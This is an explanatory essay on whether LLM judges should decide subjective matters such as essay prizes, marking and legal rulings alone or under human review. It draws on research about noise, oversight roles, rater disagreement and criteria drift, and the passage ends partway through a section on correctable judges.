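# Human-in-the-Loop and Fully Autonomous AI Systems for Subjective Judgements

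## What makes a judgement subjective, and who can make it

A judgement is subjective when informed, careful people can disagree about it and no outside fact settles it. Examples include which of two essays is better, whether a remark is insulting and what a fair award of damages would be. People have long made these judgements alone or in panels, and AI systems now make some of them. University staff have begun trying these systems for marking, and AI developers use one system to grade the output of another. An organisation that adopts such a system has to decide what part of the judgement, if any, to leave to a person. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must contribute to each decision before it is issued, whereas a fully autonomous system can issue decisions without any human contribution.

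### Between fact and liking

Disagreement doesn't reliably show that a question is subjective. Historians can argue for decades over who wrote an anonymous pamphlet, but the question has a correct answer, and a newly discovered letter could settle it. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models choose between answers, therefore uses "subjectivity" only for variation among judgements that have no unique objective ground truth.

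People also confuse subjective judgement with personal liking. Immanuel Kant's example of liking was wine from the Canary Islands. If one drinker enjoys it and another does not, neither thinks the other mistaken. But according to Kant, someone who calls a poem beautiful claims that others ought to agree and that anyone who doesn't has missed something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) accordingly places judgements of taste midway between empirical judgements and judgements of niceness. They rest on a felt response, like judgements of niceness, but the person making one claims to be correct, as when stating a fact. Similarly, a prize judge does more than report that she enjoyed an essay, and she expects to have to give reasons.

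Character Lab's *Judgment Endnotes*, which draw on the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, define a matter of judgement as a question whose correct answer nobody knows, though it is reasonable to expect that one exists and that qualified people will disagree only within limits. Cao and colleagues don't assume that such an answer exists. Some disagreement among judges is legitimate unless there is a single correct answer, in which case all of it is error. For most purposes, it is enough to claim that some verdicts are better than others and that more than one may be acceptable.

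*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to separate legitimate disagreement between raters from other variation in their answers. Suppose raters must answer yes or no to whether a remark is toxic. Some will think both answers reasonable and pick one because the form requires it. Others will misread the remark. Let θ be the distribution, across raters, of the sets of answers each would stand by after careful thought. Lapses of attention turn θ into Eθ, and the forced choice turns that into the distribution of recorded answers, O = F(Eθ). Only θ reflects real differences of view. Lapses add to noise, the unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. The model assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate, which is surely too simple, but it explains why a tally of yes and no votes cannot by itself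 reveal how subjective a question is.

### An essay prize

Most real cases mix fact with evaluation. Suppose a foundation offers a yearly prize for an essay on a public question and uses an AI system to help judge the entries. Its announced criteria are clarity, originality and strength of argument. Of the two finalists, Essay A defends a familiar position without mistakes, while Essay B has a new idea but a muddled middle section.

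Parts of judging an essay are close to factual, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject or a quotation is accurate. Other parts, such as originality, depend on what the reader has read before and what she counts as new. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) uses a roughly similar division from writing teaching, between higher-order concerns such as content and organisation and lower-order concerns such as grammar and punctuation. The open-weight language models tested in the paper often scored grammar and conventions well below the human raters' scores, and the gap was so steady that a very small sample of essays was often enough to detect it. Although grammar has rules, they don't determine how many points to deduct for, say, three comma splices.

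Two readers of the finalists could agree on everything above and still choose different winners. Cao and colleagues divide judgement into two stages, perception (which essay is clearer, which is more original) and prioritisation (how much each quality counts). They had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, overall and on 87 separate attributes. After excluding two models whose answers depended heavily on presentation order, they found that models that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 models split 8 to 11 on which was better, but all of them chose the same plan as more specific.

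The limited human evidence shows the same pattern. Seven people judging 21 contested cases agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. These averages hide large differences between attributes, and judges can disagree even on a factual one. When models split on the winner, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. Some of that gap presumably comes from counting only split cases, since models that agree on a heavily weighted attribute will seldom split on the winner.

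To describe the second stage, Cao and colleagues fit a simple formula to each model's choices:

probability of choosing A ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d records which answer has more of some attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability. For the essay prize, a large weight on originality favours essay B and a large weight on clarity favours essay A. The fitted weights describe a model's choices and may not match anything inside it, but they suggest where to look when two judges disagree and give a person something specific to change.

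Three parties have a stake in the result. The user is the person who runs the system or on whose behalf it judges, here the chair of the prize committee. The decision subject is the person whose work the system judges, here an entrant. The foundation is the organisation that answers for the result. Under the European Union's AI Act, the foundation is the "deployer" and the company that supplies the AI system is the "provider". The three parties' interests can differ. A chair with a deadline may want a defensible winner quickly, while the entrant wants her essay read properly, whether by a person or a system, and the foundation wants a result it can explain in public. The entrant never sees the button that lets the chair overrule the system, so it is of no direct use to her.

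### Who decides, and who can only step in

The foundation can divide the work in several ways. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in each, though people use both loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining them by what causes the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without their contribution, which is called constitutive involvement. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself, which is called corrective involvement. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The practical test is whether the process would still choose a prizewinner if the chair were unreachable.

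| Arrangement, from least to most automated | In the essay prize | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | The chair reads the finalists and names the winner | In the loop |
| A person decides with advice | The system ranks the finalists; nobody wins until the chair names a winner | In the loop |
| The system decides and a person may correct it | The system's choice goes out on Friday unless the chair steps in | On the loop |
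| The system decides and the loser may appeal | An entrant may ask the committee to look again | On the loop, if the appeal comes before the award takes effect |
| The system decides finally | The system's choice wins | Neither, for that verdict |

Advice and correction differ in kind, but an older and influential scale of automation does not mark the difference. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that this looks like one more increment on the scale, although the human's role has changed from permitting the action to stopping it. Someone whose signature is compulsory is therefore in the loop, however routine the signing is. For example, if the foundation's rules say that no result stands until the chair signs, she is in the loop even if she signs without reading.

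That last case shows why the distinction cannot be used to judge whether a person's involvement is worth having. A chair who clicks "approve" on every result may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that an alert person on the loop can protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. On their reading, perfunctory approval might satisfy the wording of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", but not the AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

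A chair might overrule the software now and then and still not be an independent check on it. When a criminal court judge consults a risk score but still weighs the case for herself, Baum and Laux call the arrangement complementary. In what they call a hybrid arrangement, the person could not have formed the same judgement without the system. A chair who has used the same software for ten years, and has come to see originality the way it scores it, is drifting towards the hybrid kind.

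Appeals are hard to classify. For Baum and Laux, the classification depends on whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. If the foundation holds its announcement for two weeks while entrants object, the committee member who hears the objections is on the loop. If the winner has already been paid, their scheme treats a later review only as a way to improve future decisions. An appeal that strips the winner of the prize fits neither description well. Baum and Laux allow that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, so it is probably simplest to treat such an appeal as a second decision, with the person who rules on it in the loop.

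People may keep some control even when a system makes the final decision. The foundation can write the criteria beforehand, review the results and revise the criteria for next year. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement and count it as a form of being on the loop, but it acts on the process and cannot change the outcome for anyone who lost this year.

### What an LLM judge does

Today, the AI system in the prize would most likely be an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) instructed to score or compare pieces of work. An LLM is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text in response to written input.

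To get a single score, the developer states the criteria and the scale in the instructions. In the sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developer tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, gives it a question and an answer, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. Ordinary software then extracts the number. For a pairwise choice, the developer supplies two answers and asks which is better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists common additions to the basic instruction, including a rubric (written criteria) and worked examples with the preferred answer marked.

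Models can favour whichever answer comes first, so careful users run each comparison twice with the order swapped. This gets expensive, because forty finalists make 780 pairs and therefore need 1,560 comparisons. Scoring pieces individually and comparing them in pairs can also give different results. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that a piece with the lower score could win the direct comparison, and that pairwise choices could run in circles, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. If a foundation's top three essays form such a circle, it needs another rule to choose a winner.

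*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested the scoring method on 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again in March 2026. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's most accurate version on the rest. Supplying the university's full rubric helped none of the models and made Gemini's marks clearly worse.

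All three models bunched their marks towards the middle. Two assignments that were 10 points apart in the human marks were about 3 points apart or less in the models' marks, and the models marked work that staff had placed in the top class nearly 12 points too low on average. Bunching alone would not matter for a prize, which needs only the right order, but the order was uncertain too. The rank correlation between a model's marks and the human marks ranged from 0.34 to 0.67, depending on the model and university. Human markers also disagree with each other. In earlier studies that Corsi and colleagues cite, correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, and experienced assessors in a single department applied the same criteria differently. The best model result therefore falls within the human range and the worst falls below it, with human marks as the standard throughout.

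There are three main positions on what the foundation should do. Some would install an autonomous judge, an AI system whose verdict takes effect without a person's input or approval. Others want a correctable judge, which shows its criteria and reasons and lets a person change them or the verdict. The chair would be in the loop of such a system if her signature were compulsory and on it if not. Still others would leave the decision to a person, with or without advice from a machine. The dispute depends on four questions. Do people trust a machine less when the judgement is subjective, and so show more algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a judgement from an algorithm that they would accept from a person? Do they respond differently to the system when they can see and correct it? Do human corrections improve the judgement? And whose corrections should count, the chair's, the entrant's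 or the foundation's, and when should the system hold its verdict until someone has reviewed it?

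## The case for letting the system decide alone

The argument for an autonomous judge starts from the flaws of human judges. The chair of the prize committee is more tired at her fortieth essay than at her first. She may recognise a former student's style, and a colleague reading the same essays might have picked another winner. An LLM judge is given the same instructions for every entry and has no personal ties to the entrants. In a conversation with the law professor Rapoport, the bankruptcy judge Norton recalls that her training as a new judge covered how hunger, tiredness and her own implicit biases could influence a ruling.

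Machines are also fast and cheap. Norton and Rapoport cite a comparison published in 2018 in which software reviewed confidentiality agreements in 26 seconds, while lawyers took 92 minutes. The software was also more accurate, at 94% against 85%, though finding a faulty clause is a more factual task than choosing between two good essays.

The arguments so far would also allow the chair to read and sign each verdict, but her review would bring back the old defects. If she overrules the system when she is in a generous mood, an entrant's chances depend on her mood again. The results also have to wait until she has time to look at them. Someone who wants equal treatment above all has a reason to let her set the criteria beforehand and keep her out of individual verdicts.

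Few people argue that AI systems should decide court cases alone. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critical article on the use of LLMs to interpret legal texts, describes proponents who think the models are already "good enough" for judges to consider trusting them. But these proponents want help with interpretation in actual cases, which leaves the ruling to the judge. Letting a system decide alone is easier to defend for an essay prize, where less is at stake.

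### What a machine gains by being consistent

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against inconsistent judgement in their book *Noise* (2021). They separate bias, an average error in one direction, from noise, the scatter of judgements around their average. When a correct answer exists, the two combine simply:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Scatter therefore does harm even if the high and low scores balance out. An entrant who loses because her judge was harsh gains nothing from another judge's leniency towards someone else.

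Suppose three judges each score the same essay twice, far enough apart to have forgotten their first score. The first judge gives it 4 and 6, the second 6 and 8, and the third 8 and 10. The six scores average 7, and their variance, the average squared distance from 7, is 22/6, or 3.67. Each judge's two scores are one point below and one point above that judge's average, so the variance within judges is 1. The judges' averages are 5, 7 and 9, so the variance between judges is 8/3, or 2.67.

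3.67 (total) = 1 (within judges) + 2.67 (between judges)

A machine that gives this essay a 7 every time removes both parts. If the essay has a correct score, the machine does better on average than a human score picked at random, whatever the correct score is. If it is 9, the machine's squared error is 4, while the human scores average 4 + 3.67 = 7.67. The machine doesn't have to match the human average exactly. If the correct score is 7, it could give anything from 5.1 to 8.9 and still do better on average than a random human score.

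But only the variance within judges is indisputably error. The essay didn't change between the two readings, so a judge who gives it a 4 and then a 6 has to admit that something irrelevant affected her score. The gap between a judge who averages 5 and one who averages 9 may be a real difference of view. Suppose it is, and suppose each judge's average is her considered opinion. The human scores then have an average squared error of 1 against the opinion of whichever judge the foundation appointed, while the machine's scores have one of 2.67. So the machine's earlier advantage depended on the assumption that a single correct score exists.

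The 2.67 could include two kinds of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish. Level noise arises because some judges are harsh on everything, and pattern noise because some react unusually to particular cases. Scores for a single essay can't separate the two. With many essays, the foundation could correct for general harshness without AI by comparing each score with that judge's usual one. It could also average the scores of three judges. If it drew them independently from a large pool with the same spread, the variance of the panel's score would be a third of a single judge's, about 1.22. A panel costs three times as much as one judge, so part of the machine's advantage here is price.

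Even if 5 and 9 are both reasonable scores for an entry, advocates of autonomy can fairly reply that the entrant should not lose because of which judge she was assigned. A single standard, even a debatable one, treats all entrants alike. This argument is strongest for things people are owed, such as a benefit payment or a fair sentence, and weaker for a literary prize, where entrants may reasonably want an individual reader's taste.

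Sentencing offers some evidence on the size of the effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. But the comparison favors the models, because repeated runs of one model are more like one judge ruling repeatedly than like 123 people ruling once each. The paper measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which relies on the same assumption that made 7 look like the right score for the essay.

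Much of the variation returns when different models are used. Rizner and Krzus (2025) gave several models identical cases in which one party might profit by breaking a contract and paying compensation. One model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another 100%. Instructing models to act as an attorney moved their advice in opposite directions in different model families. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, his own article on the study, Rizner calls the choice of model an exercise of legal judgement. A foundation that buys one model does judge this year's entrants by one standard, but it has chosen that standard from a very wide range, perhaps without noticing.

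### Posner's formalist machine

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has tested what kind of judge an LLM makes. In their first experiment together, reported in *Judge AI* (2025), he and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the appeal for human judges. It had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Thirty-one US federal judges and a group of law students had already decided the appeal.

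Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The students had responded in the same way, and the federal judges in the opposite way. Tech.co's *Study*, a press account, reports that GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, and that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time. The judges' figure measures the effect of sympathy, so it can't be ranked against the other two.

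In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it explicitly to consider sympathy. GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. In the formula for judges' weights, the model's weight on sympathy was almost zero, and the researchers could not raise it by asking. That should worry a foundation that hopes to control an autonomous judge through its instructions, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

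Their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, concerned a passenger hurt in a road accident after a friend had offered a lift. The court had to decide which state's law applied. The experiment varied the sympathy due to the parties, the place of the accident, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a looser standard, according to Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a post on a personal law blog. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, but the 61 federal judges in the comparison did not. The judges' decisions were inconsistent and contained occasional errors of fact or law, according to the University of Chicago's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

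Posner and Saran counted a decision as correct only if it followed the law, and they concede that a judge applying a loose standard may be using discretion that the standard gives her. The experiment is good evidence that the newer models apply a stated rule more reliably than busy judges do. It is weaker evidence that they could judge originality for a foundation, because nobody has written a rule for originality.

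Posner himself doubts that the machine's strictness is a merit. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote from *Judge AI*, he and Saran argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. Their evidence is that GPT resembled the law students, and Posner asked a lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran reason that unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT must be worse than the professionals.

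The inference is weaker than it looks because judges differ from students in age and in how they were selected, as well as in experience. Experience can also teach bad habits along with wisdom, and being lenient to a defendant because a brief portrays him warmly is close to the favouritism that an autonomous judge is supposed to remove. The sample is also small, with about eight judges for each version of the appeal if they were split evenly. Finally, the result concerns bias more than noise. If all the judges favoured the sympathetic defendant by the same amount, there would be no noise, but people would still disagree about whether favouring him was mercy or error.

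Norton says she will reluctantly create a bad precedent if the law and the evidence compel her to, which resembles GPT-4o's approach. Posner could explain this by what he calls the paradox of the official story, in which judges publicly justify decisions in one way and reach them in another. A model trained on published opinions learns the justifications. He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. On this view, a system could write a faultless opinion and still lack whatever makes experienced judges good at the job.

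He and Saran accepted that a strict machine might have some uses. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, draft the summary of their study, and Claude wrote that AI could be valuable where human emotion might cloud a judgement. They kept the sentence but added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

### How closely the machines match people

The legal experiments may only show that machines can follow rules, so the case for letting a machine judge a prize needs evidence from tasks with no rule to follow. Salinas (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. In a blind comparison of tutoring answers written by LLMs and by other professors, law professors' preferences were consistent with one another and often favoured the LLMs. They flagged 3.53% of the LLM answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. Salinas also reports that a separate LLM judge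 could reliably extend the evaluation to other models. However, the professors shared professional standards, and a machine can imitate people's judgements more easily when those people agree.

An LLM judge does worse with people who disagree. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both tasks, and each annotator made 100 judgements per task. They could choose either reply or "neutral", so random guessing would match their choices 33% of the time. An ordinary LLM judge, with no information about the individual, matched a person's choice 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness.

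One remedy is to fit the judge to one person's taste. In a study by He and colleagues, the model's instructions included examples of a person's earlier judgements, sometimes with that person's spoken explanations and sometimes with a log of their clicks and reading times. The researchers tested the model on 60 judgements it had not seen. Explanations helped most, and the click logs often made the predictions worse. Their recommended version used eight examples with explanations and reached 58% on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness.

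Some of this gain came from using the evaluator's own examples, which worked better than another person's by about three percentage points on harmlessness and four on helpfulness. Evaluators disagreed with the majority on a little over a fifth of the items. On those items, the personalised judge predicted the evaluator's choice about 36% of the time, while a forecast of the majority view would always be wrong. Yet the method did not significantly beat always guessing a person's most frequent answer. People who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the majority were the hardest to predict, although a personalised judge would be most useful for them.

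As the variance example shows, this evidence has a gap. He and colleagues did not ask the evaluators to judge the same pairs again later. A result of 58% is fairly good if a person would repeat only 70% of her own choices, but poor if she would repeat 95% of them. The models they tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are also several generations old. Newer models may do better, but even a more capable model can't learn a preference from examples that don't reveal it.

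Another option is to combine several machine judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) built ten LLM judges, each scoring one quality such as clarity or truthfulness, and trained a small model to weigh their scores. The best single judge explained 35% of the variance in the target preferences, a plain average of the ten explained 50%, and the trained combination explained 58%. However, the target preferences came from an LLM playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so whether the method would approximate human preferences is an open question.

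So an LLM judge for the essay prize would probably agree with a given committee member more often than chance, but far from always. The university marking trial pointed the same way. Human judges also agree only moderately with each other, so moderate agreement doesn't rule out good judging, but it isn't evidence of it either. An autonomous system needs such evidence more than an advisory one, because nobody reads its verdicts before they take effect. A lay committee also can't rely on how well the verdicts are written to tell whether they are sound. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam (2025)* tested three models on a Polish qualifying exam for members of a public appeal board. The models' written rulings could look professionally drafted to non-experts, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%.

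### Errors that every copy shares

Consistency is a drawback when a model's verdicts are wrong, because the same prejudice affects every entry and other models may well share it. On a panel of human judges with different prejudices, those prejudices partly cancel out.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) found a prejudice of this sort in judgements of literary style. The study used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, it paired an English translation of Queneau's version with a version by GPT-4, and asked 556 people and 13 AI models which passage fitted the style better. Some judges saw no information about authorship, some saw the true labels and some saw the labels reversed.

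| Condition | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same throughout, so the difference between the last two rows measures the effect of the label. It is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. Queneau's fame doesn't explain the effect, because the models showed a similar bias when Haverals and Martin replaced the labels with plain "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again when the choice was between "an award-winning AI" and "a human". In a second study, where 14 models judged passages written by all 14, the effect was 25.8 points. Evaluators also reversed their criteria, praising a feature under one label and faulting it under the other.

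An essay prize could avoid this bias by removing every statement about authorship before the system sees the essays. Otherwise, an entrant who disclosed that she had used AI for her draft would be marked down, and a machine judge would mark her down more than a human one would. But the foundation can only hide cues it knows about. Haverals and Martin found this one through a controlled experiment, and someone reading the verdicts would have seen only confident remarks about style. The models were also less consistent than the ideal machine that always gives a 7, with an average consistency score of 0.78 over three runs of the same comparison.

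To test a search system, engineers need to know which results are relevant to a query, and they have traditionally paid people to judge this. An LLM can do it for much less and often agrees with the human assessors. But full automation is circular. A model is likely to favour results from search systems built on the same model or a similar one, which biases comparisons between systems. If engineers train a search system on the model's judgements, the system may never become better than those judgements. Models might also come to judge relevance better than people do, but this would be hard to detect while human judgement is the standard.

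A more capable model doesn't obviously solve this problem, which comes from using the same kind of system to produce the work and to judge it. The objection is strongest when AI developers let one model grade another, but it also applies to the essay prize if some entrants write with the model that does the judging. People can guard against this circularity by continuing to judge a sample themselves, which would be compatible with letting the system decide the individual cases.

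Two further objections apply even to an accurate system. People may revise their criteria as they judge, which a system with fixed instructions cannot do for them, and some people believe a machine should not make certain decisions, no matter how well it makes them.

### How far autonomy has gone

AI systems most often judge alone where no entrant is waiting for the result. Developers use LLM judges in place of human preferences to train other models, and Sprejer and colleagues also describe using them to choose which model should answer a user's query. A person may check samples of the scores, but requiring approval for each one would defeat the purpose of automating them.

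Courts have used AI only for advice. According to the University of Chicago's report, surveys suggest that a majority of US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and said so in his opinion, although the outcome of the case did not depend on the answer.

Posner thinks AI may first become established in private arbitration, where the parties take a dispute to a decision-maker outside the courts. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such disputes, has developed an AI arbitrator. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner reports on the work of Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, on the project. The attraction is that the system would always have time for every case, though it would make mistakes, as judges do.

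The name "AI arbitrator" suggests more autonomy than the association has claimed. The association has presented it as a human-in-the-loop system, in which the software prepares a decision and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it. If there is no award until the arbitrator signs it, the software only advises, no matter how much of the text it wrote.

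## The case for a judge that shows its reasons and can be corrected

An arbitrator who can only sign or reject an award drafted by software cannot tell the software that it gave one consideration too much weight. With a correctable AI judge, she could see the criteria and reasons behind the draft, change any she disagrees with, and expect later drafts to reflect the change. The case for such a system rests on three claims: that the right standard depends partly on the user, that people often discover their standard only while judging, and that an averaged score hides legitimate disagreement.

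### A standard that lies partly in the user

Two foundations could each offer an essay prize for originality, one meaning a thesis that nobody has published and the other a fresh voice on an old subject. A language model can supply a definition of originality, but nothing in the essays shows which definition a foundation has in mind, so someone has to ask the foundation.

People can mean very different things by the same word. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, asked 15 practitioners at IBM to write a criterion for whether an email about an office Christmas party was inclusive. Some thought the email should mention every holiday, from Hanukkah to Diwali. Others thought it should mention no particular culture, and others only that it should not favour one. One participant interpreted the word financially and checked the gift exchange against a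 $40 limit. An email that lists five festivals passes the first test but fails the second, and a more capable model would be no better at identifying which test the company wanted.

Models can't settle what a rubric means without human input either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model rewrote parts of a rubric using the items on which a panel of LLM judges had disagreed and the judges' stated reasons, but no human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with each other, but no more with people than before.

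However, an advocate of autonomy can accept all this and reply that the foundation need only be asked once, before the judging starts. Developers could also infer the standard from a person's past choices, as He and colleagues did with limited success. So the first claim shows that a person must contribute something at the start, but it doesn't yet show that anyone should be able to correct the system once it is running.

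The claim also holds only where the user is entitled to set the standard. A manager may decide what kind of party invitation she wants to send, but the head of a compensation tribunal may not decide for herself what counts as a fair award. A system that learned her personal idea of fairness would be learning the wrong standard.

### Criteria that change during the judging

Asking people once for their standard may not be enough, because they may be unable to state all of it in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and influential reason for this doubt. The paper introduced EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check large numbers of LLM outputs. The user writes criteria or accepts suggested ones, then marks a sample of outputs good or bad. Meanwhile, the tool generates several automatic checks for each criterion and keeps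 the ones that best match the user's marks.

Nine practitioners tried EvalGen, most of them on a prompt that extracted the names of things such as companies from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they found out what their criteria were by marking. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, and later wanted to pass outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," hadn't considered whether "#Nike" was acceptable until some outputs kept the hash sign and others dropped it.

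Five of the nine participants showed both forms of drift. Marking some outputs before writing any criteria helped, but the participants who did so still revised their criteria afterwards. The study was small, with developers working in sessions of about an hour, and their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the revisions depended on which outputs people saw, so new outputs could always prompt new revisions. They compare the process to courts, which never finish working out their standards, and to teachers who amend a marking scheme as they find common errors. Extracting names from tweets is also a fairly factual task, and criteria for originality would presumably drift at least as much.

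Later work found the same thing. In a post by the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, Ashktorab reports that users' criteria depend on context and evolve as they see more outputs. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people with experience of LLM evaluators refine scores for tasks such as ranking résumés and marking essays. Nine struggled to take in the range of material or to state complete criteria for it. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent, but the IBM group reached its view with different users and a different tool.

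Drift may be learning or a lowering of standards. A chair who has read ten muddled essays may come to think that a muddled middle section is forgivable. She may have learned how hard it is to write an ambitious argument, or just got used to bad writing. Some of the EvalGen participants adjusted their criteria to fit what the model tended to produce, which looks more like a lowering of standards. One participant made the opposite mistake and, to stay consistent with earlier marks, twice failed an output that seemed acceptable. A correctable judge makes it easy to change a standard, but it can't show that the new standard is better. The chair can partly check this by rereading the first few essays and asking whether she would defend the new standard for them too.

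The chair could also handle drift with less work. She could mark twenty of last year's essays, revise her criteria until they stop changing, and then lock them and let the system judge alone. One EvalGen participant recommended a trial of about that size. Such a trial would probably catch most of the drift, but it would not help with an entry unlike anything in the sample, which is the kind of entry a prize for originality is meant to find.

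### Disagreement that an average hides

Suppose one essay gets a 6 from both of its readers, and another gets a 3 and a 9. Both average 6, so a system trained to predict the average would treat them alike. But a committee choosing between them would want to know that the second essay's readers disagreed sharply.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in the moderation of online comments. Developers usually pay several people to label each comment, treat the majority's answer as correct and train a classifier on it. This discards minority views before training begins. Gordon and colleagues kept the individual labels from a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated 107,620 comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

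Their method works in three stages:

1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a comment that nobody has rated. It combines the text with the rater's own record and the groups the rater belongs to, much as a film service predicts what a customer will enjoy.
2. The operator fills twelve jury seats by description, for example six women and six men, with a given mix of races or political views.
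3. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury. The verdict is that of the median jury.

The predictions missed an individual's rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. A version that used only people's group membership missed by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating raters as individuals. The conventional classifier was especially inaccurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, versus 0.65 with the new method.

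Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of the results. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share they had among the original raters. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the conventional classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed on 46.4% of the reversed comments and on 37.2% of the rest. But the new method was more accurate than the conventional classifier even when the mix of raters stayed the same, so some of the reversals may come from better prediction rather than from who sat on the jury.

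More recent work still finds that it matters which people do the judging. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares different pools of human annotators and finds that they disagree substantially about individual items, even though this may not show up in a ranking of a few AI systems. That disagreement matters to a prize committee, which judges individual items. Running one model several times does not give a foundation a range of views. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a single small model chose correctly 46.3% of the time on a test with known answers, and a majority vote of five runs scored 48.2%. The votes tended to be wrong on the same items.

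Jury learning software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, a feature that would suit a correctable judge well. If replacing one juror of twelve is enough, the operator knows that the verdict depends on who was chosen. She can also abuse her control over who is on the jury, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. The software also only predicts the jurors' opinions. The jurors never deliberate, and no real person has confirmed the opinions attributed to them.

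Disagreement is a reason to let people see and change whose views count. It is a weaker reason to have a person review each verdict, since a moderator could choose the jury once and let the classifier run alone. Drift is the better reason to keep accepting corrections.

### From stated criteria to a corrected verdict

A correctable judge for the essay prize would start with written criteria. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form on which people using an LLM judge record what they want to evaluate, which criteria they use as a proxy for it, and where those criteria fall short. The foundation might define originality as making a claim the committee has not seen before, and acknowledge that a brilliant restatement of an old claim will score badly.

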